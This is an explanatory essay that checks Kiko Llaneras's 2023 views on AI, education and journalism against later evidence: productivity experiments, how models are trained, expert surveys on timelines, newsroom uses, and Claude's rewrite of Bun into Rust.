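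Some of his seven reasons would hold without AI. Police officers already deal with computer crime, for example, and lawyers with digital rights. But AI could make programming easier, as the computational linguist Carmen Torrijos had suggested to him. He imagined telling Excel aloud to convert a column into euros or calculate a weekly average. More people could then program, whatever they had studied.

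He was less sure about creative work, because he considers it reckless to predict how people will use a new technology, but he thought anyone who ends up writing or painting with AI would do well to understand it. He also gave a career reason. Engineers of his generation took business degrees so that they wouldn't end up working for a business graduate. Similarly, he argued, young data scientists who ignore the human side of their algorithms may end up working for a philosopher who knows something about algorithms.

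The prediction about programming held up well. In March 2023, a month after the essay, Microsoft announced an Excel assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language. By 2025, describing a program to an AI and accepting the code unread was common enough to have a name, "vibe coding". The philosopher also has a real counterpart in Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy and leads work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

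It is harder to say whether AI rewards people who know both fields. If a model can write code for a historian and explain history to a programmer, knowing both might be worth less. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 professionals did short writing tasks, and some of the participants used ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and produced work that graders rated 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most, apparently because the model supplied a skill they lacked.

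Nicholas Otis and colleagues found a different pattern when they gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Businesses that were already doing well improved, while weaker ones did worse. AI advice may be more useful to people who can tell which parts to ignore. Together, the two experiments suggest that Llaneras's argument is stronger when people have to judge an AI's work than when they only need the result, though neither tested a mix of scientific and humanistic knowledge.

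### Questions of value

Llaneras thinks it naive to expect a purely technical solution to human affairs. Calculation cannot determine how to weigh the happiness of swimming in the sea against the risk of drowning, or what today's children should sacrifice for the generation of 2100. He found the idea of a scientist or an AI settling such questions either laughable or terrifying. He wrote that people already settle them every day, when a hospital decides which patients to treat first or a town sets its budget.

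Another of his examples is an education system that helps eight children out of ten but does less for the other two. Suppose a reform raises the marks of eight pupils by 5 points each and lowers those of the two weakest by 10. The average rises by 2 points:

(8 × 5 − 2 × 10) / 10 = 2

Someone who thinks a point matters three times as much to the weakest pupils would count those pupils' loss as 60 instead of 20, and reject the reform. Both people can accept every figure in the data and still disagree about the weight, which further testing cannot determine.

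He was just as critical of people who ignore science. Empathy and intuition cannot show that newborns are safer sleeping on their backs. So his position is that evidence should settle questions of fact, while the people affected by a trade-off should decide how to make it.

Language models make that division harder to keep. A company that builds one has to decide which requests the model should refuse and what counts as a good answer, so some choices about values are already in the product when people start using it. Many of those choices enter the model during a stage of training that Llaneras mentions only loosely.

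### How a language model learns

In the essay, Llaneras wrote that language models are trained by reinforcement and learn somewhat haphazardly. That describes only a small part of how the models of early 2023 were trained.

Most of their training was text prediction. The developers give the model the start of a passage, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the penalty is

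−ln p

For the words "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a 20% chance receives a penalty of 1.61, and one that gives it 50% receives 0.69. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to reduce the penalty. As with the Brier score for human forecasters, exaggerated confidence leads to a higher penalty in the long run than an accurate probability.

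Reinforcement comes later. The model writes complete answers, and people, or a second model trained on people's ratings, score them. The developers then adjust the first model to make highly rated answers more likely. This stage does involve trial and error, and the raters' and the company's ideas of a good answer have much of their influence here.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported how much computing work both stages took in a 2022 paper on the method behind ChatGPT. Training GPT-3 to predict text had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the reinforcement stage took 60, less than 2% as much.

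Training has since moved closer to Llaneras's description. Developers now use far more reinforcement, especially on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement on the same scale as text prediction. The slip matters little to the essay's argument, which depends on models not following rules that a programmer wrote by hand, and that is true of both stages of training.

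### The survey behind the date 2061

Llaneras opened the essay with a recent study that had asked hundreds of experts for the year by which human-like AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Half of them named a year before 2061, and 90% named one within the next hundred years. Llaneras, who will turn 80 in 2061, concluded that he and his readers might live to see it.

He does not name the study, but it was probably the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI by the research group AI Impacts. Max Roser, who later praised "Think Clearly", gave the same two figures in his summary of that survey. AI Impacts received answers from 738 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The definition in its question was stricter than "human-like" suggests, because unaided machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

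The group repeated the survey in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and its more capable successor GPT-4, and 2,778 researchers answered. In one year, the combined estimate of the 50% date had moved from 2060 to 2047.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their combined date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled forecast, and neither date deserves much confidence. Llaneras needed only the weaker point that many experts thought human-level AI could arrive within a lifetime, and the later round strengthened it.

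### AI in the newsroom

In March 2024, a year after the essay, Llaneras talked to Arias about what journalists could do with AI. He thought the challenge was to find good uses for it while it was advancing so quickly, and that many of those uses were still hard to imagine.

He suggested analysing image collections too large for anyone to look through. A newspaper could, for example, use Google Street View to count the men and women visible in different streets at different times. Places where few women appear might be unsafe or hard to reach. The same approach could find the areas with the most trees.

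Researchers had already done something similar with cars. In 2017 Timnit Gebru and colleagues published an analysis of 50 million Street View images from 200 American cities. A program identified the make, model and year of each car, and the researchers used this data to estimate local income, education and voting. One person working without a break, at ten seconds an image, would have needed almost 16 years to go through them all.

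Counting people would be harder. Google's cars take pictures mostly by day, and the public site gives only the month and year, so reporters would need other images to compare different hours. A program might also recognise women less reliably in dark, narrow streets than in sunny squares, which could produce a false difference in the count. The count would be a reason to send a reporter to the street, but by itself it would be weak evidence of why women were absent.

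Llaneras also suggested using AI to turn large amounts of text into structured data. A model could read thousands of parliamentary speeches and fill in a table with the speaker, date and subject of each. This lets a small newsroom take on projects that once required a team of developers, and makes it easier to try out ideas.

But a small error rate can make the results unreliable when the subject is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 speeches are about housing. A model finds 95% of them, or 190, and wrongly labels 2% of the other 9,800, or 196, as housing speeches. More than half of the speeches it selected would then be about something else, although it classified about 98% of all the speeches correctly. Reporters could discover this by reading a random sample of the selected speeches.

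Another possibility was the personalised story, in which readers would enter a few facts, such as their age and where they live, and get a version that fits them. With 50 provinces and 80 ages there would be 4,000 versions, too many for an editor to read. The editor can check everything once if the newspaper fills a fixed text with figures from a table, but if a language model writes each version, any of them could contain a different mistake.

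He said AI was not yet precise enough for detailed infographics, but could already help turn images into 3D models or animate the path of water in a tsunami. He said it might also take over tedious jobs such as translating the text inside a chart. The limit on infographics did not last long. In November 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator it promoted for making infographics with readable text in several languages. Newspapers still have to check that the numbers are right, so his condition that people supervise the work remains sensible.

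### Programmers as editors

Llaneras told Arias that everyone who programs was already using AI. That was an exaggeration in March 2024. In a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow two months later, 62% of respondents said they used AI tools, up from 44% the year before.

His more careful forecast was that AI would write more and more code, and programmers would become editors more than writers. They would still have to know how to read and adjust the code to make sure it worked and was safe. He called it an open question how much programming people would need to know.

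Jarred Sumner's July 2026 account, "Rewriting Bun in Rust", is a demanding test of this. Sumner created Bun, a tool for running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. He described moving about 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Claude wrote the code, and one engineer supervised.

The first half of the forecast held up completely. The second half needs a change, because an editor reads the text. The software company SmartBear advises programmers to review no more than 500 lines an hour. If the new version was about as long as the old one, reading it at that speed would take 1,070 hours. There are only 264 hours in 11 days, so one person could not have checked all the code line by line.

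A supervisor can instead decide what the AI should do, choose the tests the program must pass, and read the parts where something looks wrong. This still requires understanding software well, perhaps better than editing does, because a badly chosen test lets mistakes through throughout the program. Llaneras was right that judgement would remain important, but in this case most of it went into checking what the program did rather than reading its code.

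Bun was also a favourable case. When engineers move a program to a new language, they can use the old version as a reference, running both and comparing the results. A new product has no earlier version, so somebody has to decide what it should do. Sumner also wasn't a neutral observer, because Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025.

### Dangers and benefits

The headline of the 2024 interview came from Llaneras's remark that attention to AI's dangers should not hide its potential for new uses and benefits. He did not deny the dangers and accepted that there was a debate about them.

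Spanish newspapers had given the dangers some attention. *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (2026) examined how the media discussed AI's risks, using 2,705 texts that six Spanish newspapers published in the year after ChatGPT's launch. On average, each newspaper published more than one of these texts a day. The researchers did not set out to count articles about benefits, so the study can't show whether the coverage was unbalanced.

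Llaneras's remark is reasonable advice for a newsroom looking for useful tools. It is less helpful for deciding how much risk to accept, since a long list of benefits does not make a serious danger smaller. By his own argument about values, that decision also requires judging how much the benefits and the danger matter.

Neither the essay nor the interview discusses the chance of an AI catastrophe or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. If the survey was his source, Llaneras took only the date from it. A short essay about education and an interview about journalism are no basis for guessing what he thinks of that estimate.

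### The charts of August 2026

Llaneras returned to the subject with two colleagues on 29 August 2026, in *Charts that explain the rise of artificial intelligence* (Llaneras, Montalvo and Casse, 2026). Its summary lists three signs of that rise: models keep improving, technology companies keep gaining value on the stock market, and hundreds of millions of people use a technology that arrived only recently.

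In a February 2023 essay, Llaneras wrote that expectations of AI were probably inflated, though he was certain it would have consequences. He was right about the consequences, but his caution about what the models could do now looks misplaced. The essay mentions correcting a block of code as an example of their new abilities, and three and a half years later Claude rewrote a program of half a million lines.

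The number of users is also well supported. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so "hundreds of millions" was cautious. But the number of users doesn't measure how much they benefit, because someone who asks for a recipe once a week counts as much as an engineer who works with AI all day.

Share prices are the weakest of the three signs, because they reflect the profits investors expect as well as those a company already makes. If a company earns €2 a share each year and its shares cost €100, investors would need 50 years to earn back the price at current profits, but they pay it because they expect profits to grow. A rising price can mean that AI is proving valuable or that expectations have become inflated again, so his 2023 warning still applies to the market, though no longer to the models.
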